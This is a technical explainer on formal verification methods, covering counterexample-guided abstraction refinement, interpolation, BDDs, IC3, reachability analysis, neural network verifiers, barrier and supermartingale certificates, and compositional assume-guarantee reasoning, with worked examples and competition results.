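Clarke and colleagues wanted the coarsest split that removes the counterexample, because it gives the smallest new abstraction. They proved that finding this split is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can find it quickly in every case.

The difficulty comes from how their tool represents abstractions. It puts variables that occur together in the program's conditions into clusters and abstracts each cluster separately. For two variables x and y with three values each and the conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2, it sorts the nine pairs of values into five groups. To split an abstract state, the tool has to divide the values of at least one cluster. Two values can stay together if this never puts a state from the replay in the same group as a state with a move into the next abstract state. Since the undecided states can go on either side, value 1 can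 be compatible with value 2, and value 2 with value 3, while 1 and 3 are incompatible. Sorting the values into the fewest sets of mutually compatible ones is then a well-known hard graph problem. A fast algorithm exists when no states are undecided, so the tool assigns all the undecided states to one side.

Even a perfect solution to this problem would not have helped with the counter. There are 2^997, or about 10^300, equally coarse ways to divide the large group in two so that 0 and 499 are apart. Only the split into even and odd numbers lets the next check succeed. The part with 0 must have no move into the other part, so it has to contain every even number. It cannot contain an odd number, because repeatedly adding 2 to any odd number leads to 499. The success of CEGAR depends on finding such a predicate, and a single counterexample may give very little information about which predicate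 that is.

### How tools find predicates

With k predicates, an abstraction can have up to 2^k abstract states, one for each combination of true and false. Twenty predicates allow about a million, so adding predicates freely brings back state explosion. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes two common remedies, which are to build the abstraction only as far as the search reaches and to keep a separate set of predicates for each program location.

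One way to find predicates is to work backwards from the violation with weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a statement is the least that must be true before a step for the statement to be true after it. For the counter not to be at 501 after a step, it must not be at 499 before the step, and for it not to be at 499, it must not have been at 497 one step earlier. Working backwards like this is the slow strategy in the table.

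Another way is to use a proof that the spurious path is impossible. The tool cuts the path in two and looks for a Craig interpolant, which is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only values that both parts share. In the counter's first spurious path, the first part implies that x is 2 after one step, and the second part requires x to be 501. "x = 2", "x < 501" and "x is even" are all interpolants, but only "x is even" is enough to verify the counter. Tools usually extract interpolants from the proof because a proof tends to leave out irrelevant facts.

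Rümmer shows how well this can work on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The program starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each round replaces a by b and b by a + b. The property is that the final a is never negative. The predicate "a ≥ 0" is not enough to prove this, because the abstraction then allows b to be −1, which becomes the value of a in the next round. One interpolant for a two-round run is "b ≥ 1", a fact about b, which the property does not mention. If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1 hold before a round, they also hold after it, so these two predicates prove the property for any number of rounds.

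Interpolants from a path of a given length rule out every error path of that length. Longer ones may remain, so the tool can end up adding one predicate for each length. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) reports that the methods of the time often ran forever in this way, even on simple examples. In principle, a tool could add every possible predicate one at a time until it had enough, but Jhala and McMillan point out that the exponential amount of computation makes this impractical. Their method restricts interpolants to a small language and extends that language only when it contains no suitable interpolant. If predicates that prove the property exist, the method eventually finds a sufficient set.

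The choice of predicate language can greatly affect the size of a proof. If the tool can only compare x with constants, a proof for the unbounded counter still exists, but it has to list every even value from 0 to 500 and then add "or x ≥ 502". A language that includes divisibility needs only one predicate. Some researchers now ask language models to suggest predicates.

CEGAR always terminates on a finite model, because each split adds at least one group and there cannot be more groups than concrete states. With 10^30 states, that limit is too large to be useful in practice. For programs with unlimited memory, no refinement method can guarantee termination, for the same reason that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata. In practice, interpolation still often succeeds on such programs.

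### Results in hardware and software

Clarke and colleagues first tested CEGAR on five public hardware designs, comparing it with the same model checker using a simpler reduction that removes only variables that cannot affect the property. On the largest design, a PCI bus, CEGAR took about a quarter of the time. They describe the memory saving during the check as an order of magnitude, but only one design reached that, with a factor of 39. The other four used about 4 to 65 percent less memory.

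The more impressive test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The model had about 10,000 lines of code and 500 latches, each storing one bit, so it had up to 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) states. Two leading model checkers failed on it. Running on a 200 MHz PC with 1 GB of memory, the CEGAR tool abstracted 144 of the roughly 350 variables, refined the abstraction three times, and found a previously unknown bug. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already reduced the design by hand from about 61,500 lines, so they had done much of the abstraction themselves.

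Developers of software checkers soon adopted the method. Microsoft's SLAM project checked Windows device drivers. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) lists SLAM among the early users of predicate abstraction.

The best public comparison of current tools is the annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP. In 2026 it used 36,402 tasks with C programs and allowed each tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists Ultimate Automizer, whose core is a CEGAR loop, as the overall winner. It had also won in each of the previous three years, according to Ultimate's *Awards* page. When Ultimate Automizer finds a spurious path, it uses interpolants to build an automaton that recognises many other impossible paths,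 of different shapes and lengths, and excludes them all at once.

Ultimate Automizer solved 16,550 of the tasks, or 45 percent. CPAchecker, which combines CEGAR with many other techniques, solved 59 percent but came second on points, partly because proving a program correct earns twice as many points as finding a bug. Ultimate Automizer declared three faulty programs correct. In theory, a sound abstraction prevents this error, but the tool is a large program and can have bugs.

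Results vary widely with the type of program. In the detailed scores from SV-COMP (2026), CPAchecker has 927 of 929 points for product lines, which are families of similar programs, but only 327 of 1,951 for the hardware tasks, where no tool has more than 450. On software systems, a category that includes Linux drivers and code from Amazon and Intel, Mopsa won with 2,746 of 7,140 points, compared with 1,496 for CPAchecker and 730 for Ultimate Automizer. Mopsa is an analyser that relies on abstractions its developers designed in advance. It solved only slightly more tasks than CPAchecker (1,920 versus 1,857), so the scoring exaggerates its lead. Still, abstractions chosen by people did at least as well on real-world code as automatic refinement.

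### Probabilistic counterexamples

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at each step, and the requirement is that it fails within 20 steps with probability at most 0.1. The true probability is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, so the machine violates the requirement. No single run demonstrates this, because even the most likely failing run has probability 0.01. The smallest set of runs with total probability above 0.1 contains 11 runs, those that fail at steps 1 to 11. A probabilistic counterexample is therefore a set of paths, and in an MDP it also includes a policy.

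This makes the replay less clear-cut. A path in the abstraction may have a probability of 0.05 while the concrete paths it represents have a total probability of 0.02. The abstract path is then neither real nor spurious, and the tool must check whether the whole set of paths still exceeds the limit.

Refinement also has to identify which paths matter. *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited* (2025) describes a method for Markov chains that removes states in batches and replaces them with direct transitions carrying the combined probability of all the routes through them. As soon as the probability of a path to the bad state exceeds the limit, the method goes back through the batches to find which original paths contributed to it. An earlier version had to choose the batches according to the loops in the chain, but the new one allows any batches.

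### Lower and upper bounds from a game

For MDPs, a tool can also dispense with counterexamples and calculate how much the abstraction leaves open. Suppose an abstract state contains two positions of a robot, A and B, with these collision risks:

| Position | Risk if the robot waits | Risk if it drives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The lowest risk the robot can achieve is 0.02 at A and 0.04 at B. An abstraction that treats the choice of position and the choice of action alike gives only a range of 0.02 to 0.10 for the risk. An interval MDP, which uses the same action for the whole cell, gives an upper bound of 0.05, because driving is the safer action in the worst case.

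Game-based abstraction, which Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker developed, gives the two choices to different players. One player picks the position, and the robot then picks its action. The risk is 0.04 if the first player tries to maximize it and 0.02 if that player tries to minimize it, so the lowest achievable risk lies between these two values.

The abstraction proves that the robot can keep the risk to at most 0.05 and that it cannot keep it to at most 0.01. If the requirement is 0.03, the answer depends on the position, so the tool splits A from B. In larger models, the tool looks for abstract states where the first player's choice differs between the two versions of the game, because the lost detail matters there.

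### Adaptive partitioning

SHARP, the tool presented in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026), also refines a model without counterexamples. It divides an MDP into blocks and solves each one separately, using the current values of neighbouring states at the block's edges. It then splits the blocks whose states have very different values and solves blocks again when the values at their edges change. Neural network verifiers split input regions in a comparable way.

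They compared SHARP with PRISM's explicit engine, on which it builds:

| Model | States | PRISM | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse grid, fewest expected steps | about 1 million | 113–118 s | 65 s |
| Warehouse grid, highest chance of reaching the goal | about 1 million | 47 s | 39 s |
| Sixteen tasks in sequence | 788,000 | 296 s | 153 s |
| Wireless network protocol | 97,000 | 0.05 s | 5.3 s |

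SHARP did well on models where most moves stay within a block. In the wireless protocol, three stations compete for a shared channel, so the blocks depend on each other and SHARP has to solve them repeatedly. It was about 100 times slower than PRISM on that protocol.

Refinement contributed little to the speedups on the warehouse grids. The fastest settings divided the grid into 64 blocks and never split any of them. Refinement mattered when Evangelidis and colleagues deliberately used blocks that did not fit the warehouse walls and limited the time spent on each block. In that test, splitting blocks up to two levels further reduced the error from 21.6 percent to 0.04 percent.

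SHARP also keeps every concrete state. On the million-state grids it needed 17 to 20 GB of memory, about three times as much as PRISM. It can therefore speed up analysis of a model that fits in memory, but it does not make a model with 10^12 states fit.

### Where refinement stalls

In the example of the counter, each spurious counterexample identifies a group to split, but a loose probability bound often has no single cause. Although the creeping robot from the previous section cannot reach the wall within 20 steps, the model with 12 equal cells gave an upper bound of 0.99 on its collision probability. Splitting any one cell in half lowers the bound to 0.968. After eight splits it is still 0.012, and the ninth brings it to 0. If the collision probability must be at most 0.001, the first eight splits do not prove that the robot meets this requirement, and a tool that evaluates each split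 by its immediate effect may stop early because refinement appears not to be working. Nine splits take little computation in one dimension, but in six dimensions each of these cells corresponds to a whole layer of cells.

Chaotic dynamics can make refinement endless. For example, if the doubling map from the previous section starts at exactly 0.3, it goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then back to 0.6, so it never enters an unsafe region between 0.49 and 0.51. But any cell of positive width around 0.3 doubles in width at each step until it covers the whole range, including the unsafe region. No division into such cells, however small, can prove safety for an unlimited number of steps. Even for 20 steps, the cell around 0.3 has to be less than a millionth wide. An unlimited proof needs a predicate that singles out the five exact values, and this stops working if the starting point is even slightly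 uncertain.

Replaying a counterexample on the concrete model can also be inconclusive in continuous systems, because tools can usually only overestimate the set of reachable states. If the overestimate includes unsafe states, the violation may be real or due to the overestimate. In an open environment, there may be no adequate concrete model on which to replay the counterexample.

Refinement can stall even in small discrete systems when a property depends on many variables at once. Suppose 40 switches are all off, a controller flips exactly two of them at each step, and it is unsafe for exactly one switch to be on. An abstraction that ignores even one switch cannot prove safety, because that switch might be the one that is on. A method that adds switches one by one therefore has to include all 40, which gives about 10^12 abstract states. The predicate "an even number of switches is on" proves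 safety with only two abstract states, but the states of fewer than 40 switches give no information about whether it holds.

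## How do symbolic methods and certificates avoid listing states?

A method that handles whole sets of states at once can easily deal with the 40 switches on which refinement failed. The short statement "an even number of switches is on" describes 2^39 states, or about 550 billion. A symbolic method stores such a set as a formula, a diagram or a geometric shape. The time and memory it needs depend on how complicated that description is, which may have little to do with the number of states in the set.

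### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flow chart for deciding whether a state belongs to a set. Each node stands for an on/off variable and has two arrows, one for each value, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". The variables come in the same order on every path, and the tool merges identical parts of the chart. Take the set of states in which an even number of 40 switches are on. The first switch needs one node, and each of the other 39 needs two, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. The BDD therefore uses 79 nodes to represent a set of about 550 billion states.

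The tool also builds a diagram for the moves, with two copies of each variable, one for its value before a step and one for its value after. To find the successors of a set, it joins the set's diagram to the move diagram with "and", then eliminates the variables for the old values. It adds the successors to the set and repeats this until the set stops growing. Starting with all switches off, the tool reaches every state with an even number on in 20 rounds. No set along the way needs more than 820 nodes, because at each switch the diagram only has to track how many earlier ones are on. The final set contains no state with exactly one switch on, so the system is safe.

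Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, used this method on models with more than 10^20 states, when tools that listed states could handle at most 10^8 reachable ones. Systems with many components often have a regular structure that a diagram can exploit but a table cannot. For a given order of the variables, each set has exactly one diagram, so the tool can immediately detect when the set has stopped growing. Burch and colleagues also describe how to reduce the number of rounds by combining the diagram for one move with itself to get two moves, then four, then eight. Nine doublings cover all 499 steps of the counter from the previous section, although the diagrams for long jumps can be larger.

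The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. The formula "(a and b) or (c and d)" takes four nodes in the order a, b, c, d and six in the order a, c, b, d. With 20 such pairs, an order that keeps each pair together takes 40 nodes. An order that puts the first variable of every pair before all the second variables takes about 2.1 million, because each combination of the first 20 values requires a different check of the other 20.

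No variable order keeps BDDs small for multiplication. Bryant proved in 1991 that a BDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes. That is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but Woelfel's *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (2000) raised the lower bound to 2^(n/2)/96, which is about 45 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and 2 × 10^17 for 128-bit numbers. Because of the carries, the middle bit depends on the two numbers in such a complicated way that, wherever the diagram is cut in half, a huge number of cases need different continuations. Beame and Liew (2019) point out that similar limits hold for much more general diagrams than BDDs. These limits also matter outside chip design, since physical models contain many products, such as speed times time.

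### Bounded model checking

A SAT solver takes a formula over on/off variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Bounded model checking uses one to look for a violation of a fixed length. Leaving out side constraints, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, write the formula for a violation after n steps as

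R(s_0) ∧ F(s_0, s_1) ∧ F(s_1, s_2) ∧ … ∧ F(s_{n−1}, s_n) ∧ ¬P(s_n).

R holds for starting states, F holds for a state and each possible successor, and P is the safety property. For the warehouse without an interlock and n = 2, the formula contains three copies of the robot's and the cart's positions. The solver fills them in with (1, 2), (1, 5) and (2, 2), the last of which is the collision. The tool never builds the set of reachable states. The formula grows in proportion to n, but the solving time can grow much faster.

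If the formula has no solution, the system has no violation after exactly n steps, but a longer run may still have one. Engineers in industry often accept this limit and search as deep as they can. From 2012 to 2017, the hardware model checking competition had a separate track for how many steps deep a tool could rule out violations.

### Inductive invariants and IC3

To cover runs of every length, a tool can look for an inductive invariant. This is a statement with three properties:

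1. It is true in every starting state.
2. If it is true before a move, it is also true after it.
3. It implies the safety property.

By induction, the statement then holds in every state of every run, and checking it involves at most two consecutive states at a time. For the counter that starts at 0 and must not reach 501, "x is even" is an inductive invariant. "x is not 501" is true at the start and excludes the bad state, but it is not inductive because 499 satisfies it and moves to 501.

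IC3, an algorithm that Bradley published in 2011, searches for inductive invariants by solving many small SAT problems. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) explains, it keeps a list of formulas F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on. F_0 describes the starting states, and each F_i covers at least every state that the system can reach within i steps. On a ten-bit version of the counter, IC3 could proceed like this:

1. F_0 contains only 0, and F_1 starts out as "x is not 501".
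2. The solver looks for a state in F_1 with an unsafe successor and finds 499.
3. The only successor of 0 is 2, so the counter cannot be at 499 after one step, and IC3 may remove 499 from F_1.
4. IC3 tries to remove other states together with 499. It describes 499 by its ten bits and drops bits from the description, as long as what remains does not cover 0 or 2. If it drops the nine higher bits, the description becomes "the last bit is 1", and all odd numbers go at once.
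5. Every move from F_1 now leads to an even number, so IC3 can add "the last bit is 0" to F_2 as well. F_1 and F_2 are then identical, which means that no move leads out of F_1. It is an inductive invariant, and the counter is safe.

Refinement that split off one value at a time took 499 rounds to prove the same thing. However, IC3 needs some luck in step 4. If it drops the lowest bits first, it may produce the claim that the bit worth 256 is always 0. That claim holds after one step but fails after 128, so IC3 would have to keep searching.

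Much recent work tries to improve this generalisation step. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, rIC3, that puts more effort into this step for states that have been hard to exclude. It also has its own SAT solver, because most of IC3's queries take only milliseconds and general-purpose solvers waste time on them. On a single thread with an hour per problem, rIC3 solved 606 of 840 problems from earlier competitions, and the next best tool solved 533. With a standard SAT solver instead, rIC3 solved 564.

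The 40 switches are very hard for the basic version of IC3, even though a BDD handles them with 79 nodes. IC3 builds its invariant from lemmas, each of which rules out one combination of values for some of the variables. Any combination of values for 39 or fewer switches can occur, so each lemma must include all 40 and can exclude only one state, and the proof would need 2^39 lemmas. Su and colleagues mention this weakness and include an option that lets lemmas use signals inside the circuit, which would help if one of those signals computed whether the count is even. With this option on, rIC3 solved fewer problems overall, but it solved 12 that no other configuration did. The competition version therefore runs 16 threads with different settings, including four for bounded model checking.

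### Results from the 2025 competition

Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report how current tools did with an hour per problem, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory:

| Type of problem | Problems | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 |
| Bits, "eventually" properties | 264 | nuXmv | 220 |
| Whole numbers, safety | 330 | rIC3 | 267 |
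| Whole numbers and arrays, safety | 310 | Pono | 165 |

The safety problems were harder than average. The organisers had removed 5,412 of the 20,532 available ones because every participant solved them within 10 seconds. In the two bit-level tracks, 86 of the 594 problems went unsolved by every tool, as did 171 of the 640 in the other two tracks. Arrays, which represent memory, are particularly difficult, and rIC3 does not accept them because translating an array into bits can make the model explode in size. The tool is also relatively slow on arithmetic.

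An inductive invariant is a certificate, because another program can check it without repeating the search. In the competition's bit-level safety track, an answer counts only if a separate checker confirms it. If the circuit is unsafe, the checker replays the violation. If it is safe, the tool supplies a second circuit that contains an inductive invariant, and the checker uses five SAT queries and one quick test to confirm that this second circuit proves the original safe. When the competition introduced this rule in 2024, checking all of rIC3's answers added 34 percent to its running time, according to Froleyks and colleagues. Across all tools, the certificates were on average 1.74 times as large as the circuits.

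The rule catches errors. In 2025, the checker rejected 18 of the 245 answers from the tool Avy and ran out of time on another. Participants told the organisers that writing a correct model checker took much more effort than adding certificates to it.

### Reachable sets as shapes

In a continuous system, a shape can replace the formula. The tool starts with a shape that contains every possible starting state and computes, for each step, a shape that contains every state the system could be in one step later. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for all the steps computed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use a tool of this kind that returns either "proven" or "unknown", with "unknown" covering both unsafe systems and safe ones whose shapes have become too large.

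The shapes can become too large even if the system only rotates the states. Suppose the starting states form an upright square with sides of 1 metre, each step rotates them by 45 degrees, and the tool uses upright boxes. The first box must have sides of 1.41 metres to contain the tilted square. The tool then rotates this whole box, so the next one has sides of 2 metres. After eight steps the real states are back where they started, but the box has sides of 16 metres.

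A better choice for this system is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments to a centre point. A square, for example, is the sum of two segments. A tool can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by transforming each segment. Unknown disturbances add segments at every step, so tools occasionally have to merge some, which makes the shape slightly larger.

Nonlinear systems cause errors at every step, because the tool replaces each curved function with a simpler one and adds a margin for the difference. The system then acts on the margin too. If each step adds an error of e and multiplies existing errors by L, the total after k steps is

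e + eL + eL² + … + eL^(k−1) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 2, as in the doubling map, an error of one millionth per step grows to more than 1 within 20 steps. With L = 1/2, the total never exceeds two millionths. So a tool can follow a stable system for a long time, but the shapes it computes for an unstable system soon become useless.

More accurate approximations reduce e, sometimes greatly. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point but can be very inaccurate further away. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function across the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor version of degree 10 gives a range 30 million times as wide as the true one, while the Chebyshev version gives one 1.3 times as wide. This change alone turned some answers from "unknown" to "proven". It does not reduce L, though,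 so the error still grows exponentially when the system is unstable.

### A billion dimensions

Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson showed how much structure can matter in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2019). In an affine system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. A typical example is heat spreading through a solid block. Dividing the block into 1,000 slices along each side gives a model with a billion temperatures.

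Suppose one heater starts somewhere between 90 and 110 degrees, all other starting temperatures are known, and the property concerns a single sensor. At any given time, the sensor's temperature is a constant plus a multiple of the heater's starting temperature. Its extremes occur when the heater starts at 90 or 110, so two simulations are enough to find its exact range at each time step, even though a state in this model has a billion coordinates.

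Bak, Tran and Johnson used this kind of structure. Their method works best when few starting values are uncertain, the property depends on few quantities, and each variable directly affects only a few others. It would lose its advantage if a billion starting values varied independently and the property involved each of the billion temperatures separately. The shortcut also doesn't work for nonlinear systems, because the highest sensor reading might come from a heater at 97 degrees, which two simulations at the extremes would miss.

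### Linear bounds through a neural network

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these functions is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A very small network might compute

y = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for x between 0 and 1. The output rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

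Bounding the two terms separately gives y ≤ 1, because x is at most 1 and the ReLU is at least 0. This bound is too loose because the two terms never take those values together. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then ReLU(z) is never above the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and never below αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here z = 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1.

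With α = 0, the bound on y is still 1. With α = 1/2 it becomes

y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5,

which proves the property. Verifiers therefore search for good slopes. In a deep network, they substitute the lines backwards through the layers until they have a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. The extreme value of a linear function on a box is at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients show which one, so this last step takes hardly any work.

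If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example with α = 0, it can treat z < 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. When z < 0, the ReLU is 0 and y = x. When z ≥ 0, the ReLU is 2x − 1 and y = 1 − x. In both cases y is at most 0.5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that can process tens of thousands of such cases at once on a graphics card.

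A verifier can split the input region into smaller regions, or split the problem into cases by whether individual ReLU neurons are active. Splitting the input region takes too much computation when there are many inputs, as with images. Splitting on neurons avoids this, but k neurons can still give 2^k cases, and deciding properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete.

The choice of which neuron to split therefore matters. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) treat this choice as a CEGAR problem and look at the point where the linear bound appears to violate the property. In their example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. A rule that picks the widest range splits the first. At the apparent violation, however, the first neuron's input is 8 and its upper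 line is only 1 too high, while the second neuron's input is 0 and its upper line is 2 too high, so splitting the second removes twice as much error.

### Barrier certificates

An invariant for a continuous system can take the form of a function instead of a list of shapes. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed v, and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. Define

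B = d − v²/(2a).

B = d − v²/(2a) is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. When the robot brakes fully, d and v²/(2a) both fall at the rate v, so B stays the same. A robot that starts with B ≥ 0 can therefore always keep B ≥ 0, which implies d ≥ 0. With a = 1, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. The proof covers every speed and distance for an unlimited time, without dividing them into cells.

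B is a control barrier function. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the general conditions. Every state with B ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of these states some available action must satisfy

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, B may fall. At the boundary, where B = 0, the condition requires an action that does not reduce it further. Engineers can use such a function as a safety filter, which overrides a controller's action only when the action would violate the condition.

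### Certificates for probabilities

When disturbances are random and can be arbitrarily large, no function can rule out every accident, but a certificate can limit their probability. Suppose a system has to reach a goal before it enters any unsafe state, with probability at least p. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a function V of the state that meets four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
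3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the goal where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

For p = 0.99, unsafe states must have a V of at least 100. To see why this works, follow a run until it reaches the goal or V reaches 100, and stop it there. Let V_k be the value of V after k steps, or at the stopping point if the run has already stopped, and let T_k be the number of steps it has taken. V starts at 1 or less and falls by at least ε per step on average, so

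E[V_k] ≤ 1 − ε · E[T_k].

The left side cannot be negative. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 1/ε for every k, which means that the run stops eventually with probability 1. The inequality also shows that the average of V_k is at most 1. If V_k were 100 or more with a probability above 1/100, this alone would push the average above 1. Hence

P(V_k ≥ 100) ≤ E[V_k]/100 ≤ 1/100.

V must reach 100 for a run to enter an unsafe state, so at least 99 percent of runs reach the goal before any unsafe state. The guarantee has no fixed time horizon, but it ends when the system reaches the goal.

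As an example, suppose a trolley starts at most 1 metre from its dock. At each step it rolls 1 metre towards the dock with probability 0.9 and 1 metre away from it with probability 0.1. A stairwell begins 6 metres from the dock. Take V = 3^(d−1), where d is the distance to the dock and the trolley has docked once d is 0 or less. V is positive everywhere, at most 1 at the start, and at least 3^5 = 243 in the stairwell. Its expected value after one step is

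0.9 · V/3 + 0.1 · 3V = 0.6V.

V therefore falls by 0.4V on average, which is more than 0.13 wherever d is positive. All four conditions hold, so the trolley docks safely with probability at least 0.99. Using the value of 243 raises this lower bound to about 0.996.

The true probability of falling into the stairwell is at most about 0.0015 percent, but this certificate only proves a bound of about 0.4 percent. With V = 8^(d−1), the bound drops to 0.003 percent. Both certificates are valid for the same trolley, so a weak bound may mean only that nobody has found a better function.

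### Learning a certificate

For a complicated system, there may be no obvious formula to try. Researchers then train a neural network to serve as the certificate, in a loop similar to CEGAR:

1. A learner trains the network on a sample of states and penalises it wherever it violates one of the conditions.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold in every relevant state. If it succeeds, the certificate is valid.
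3. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains the network again.

The learner may use any method, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier. The loop can also train a controller alongside the certificate, so that the controller's behaviour is easier to certify. The loop may never finish, and failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

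Step 2 is usually the bottleneck. Vertovec and colleagues speed it up for barrier functions by computing linear bounds on the network, its gradient and the system's dynamics. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. When the bounds for one of these regions neither prove nor refute the conditions, they cut it in half along its longest edge. For comparison, they gave the same networks to dReal, a general solver for formulas over real numbers:

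| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

Each row is a different control problem. The new method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two problems that dReal solved, and it ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The slowest problem took about 1,300 times as long as the fastest, although both used networks of the same size, so most of the difference must come from the control problem and the shape of the learned function.

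### Why dimension still matters

A certificate can be short, but a verifier still has to check its conditions throughout the state space. Suppose a condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at every point, and the quantity being checked changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. A check at one point then covers everything within 0.01 of it in each direction. Covering a space with sides of length 1 takes 50 points along each dimension, or about 2 × 10^20 points in 12 dimensions.

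Branch and bound does better than this uniform grid because it uses large regions wherever the margin is large. Vertovec and colleagues needed small regions mainly where the barrier function or its condition was close to 0. But the boundary of a 12-dimensional safe region has 11 dimensions, so covering just the boundary would still take about 50^11 small cells. For supermartingales, the verifier must also bound an expected value, which may mean dividing up the possible values of the noise as well.

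For the braking robot and the trolley, a few lines of algebra replace all these cells. Automatic methods can also use algebra instead of cells when the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, by proving that an expression is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. Neural networks rarely have this kind of structure, and the flexibility of neural certificates makes them both easier to find and harder to check.

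Reachability tools can work in higher dimensions if they cover a much smaller part of the state space. EasyChair's *ARCH25* (2025) describes a competition in which five tools analysed 12 systems with neural controllers. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports experiments with up to 72 dimensions, using neural networks for the controllers and for some of the models of how objects move. Shen and Chou tested their method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Their tool starts from a small box around the robot's estimated state and encloses the states the robot could be in while following one candidate plan. It describes each reachable set with simple polynomials whose size grows only with the square of the dimension.

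Shen and Chou's robot replans as it goes, so each calculation starts again from a small box. This limits how far the overestimate can grow. Each proof covers only the next stretch of the plan, and the robot needs a new proof every time it replans.

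## Can a large environment be checked piece by piece?

A robot that replans as it goes divides a long task into short stretches of time. In compositional reasoning, engineers instead divide the environment into parts, check each part separately and combine the results. Dalrymple's plan to build world models out of parts depends on it, and ARIA is funding a modelling language for those models.

The difficulty is that a part usually behaves well only if its surroundings do. The warehouse robot is safe only because an interlock holds the cart in cell 5 while the robot is in cell 1 or 2. Assume-guarantee reasoning turns such a condition into an explicit assumption A and proves a property P in two steps:

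1. Part 1 satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. Part 2 always satisfies A.

The two parts together therefore satisfy P. In the warehouse, part 1 is the robot, part 2 is the cart with its interlock, and P is "the robot and the cart are never in the same cell". A is "the cart uses only cells 2 and 5, and does not leave cell 5 while the robot is in cell 1 or 2". Each part can then be checked without considering the other's motor, battery or radio.

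Suppose an environment has ten parts with 1,000 states each, which gives 10^30 joint states. If ten states are enough to describe what each part needs from the other nine, each local check covers at most 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, and all ten checks together cover at most 10^5.

When the system is safe, a suitable A always exists, because part 2 can serve as its own description. Using part 2 itself saves no work, so the method only helps if A is much smaller. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) report that their success on large problems depended critically on building good abstractions of this kind.

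### Circular arguments

Parts of an environment often depend on each other, so reasoning about them separately can be circular. Suppose someone proves that robot 1 obeys the traffic rules as long as robot 2 does, and that robot 2 obeys them as long as robot 1 does. Both statements also hold if both robots break the rules at the same moment, so they do not prove that either robot obeys them.

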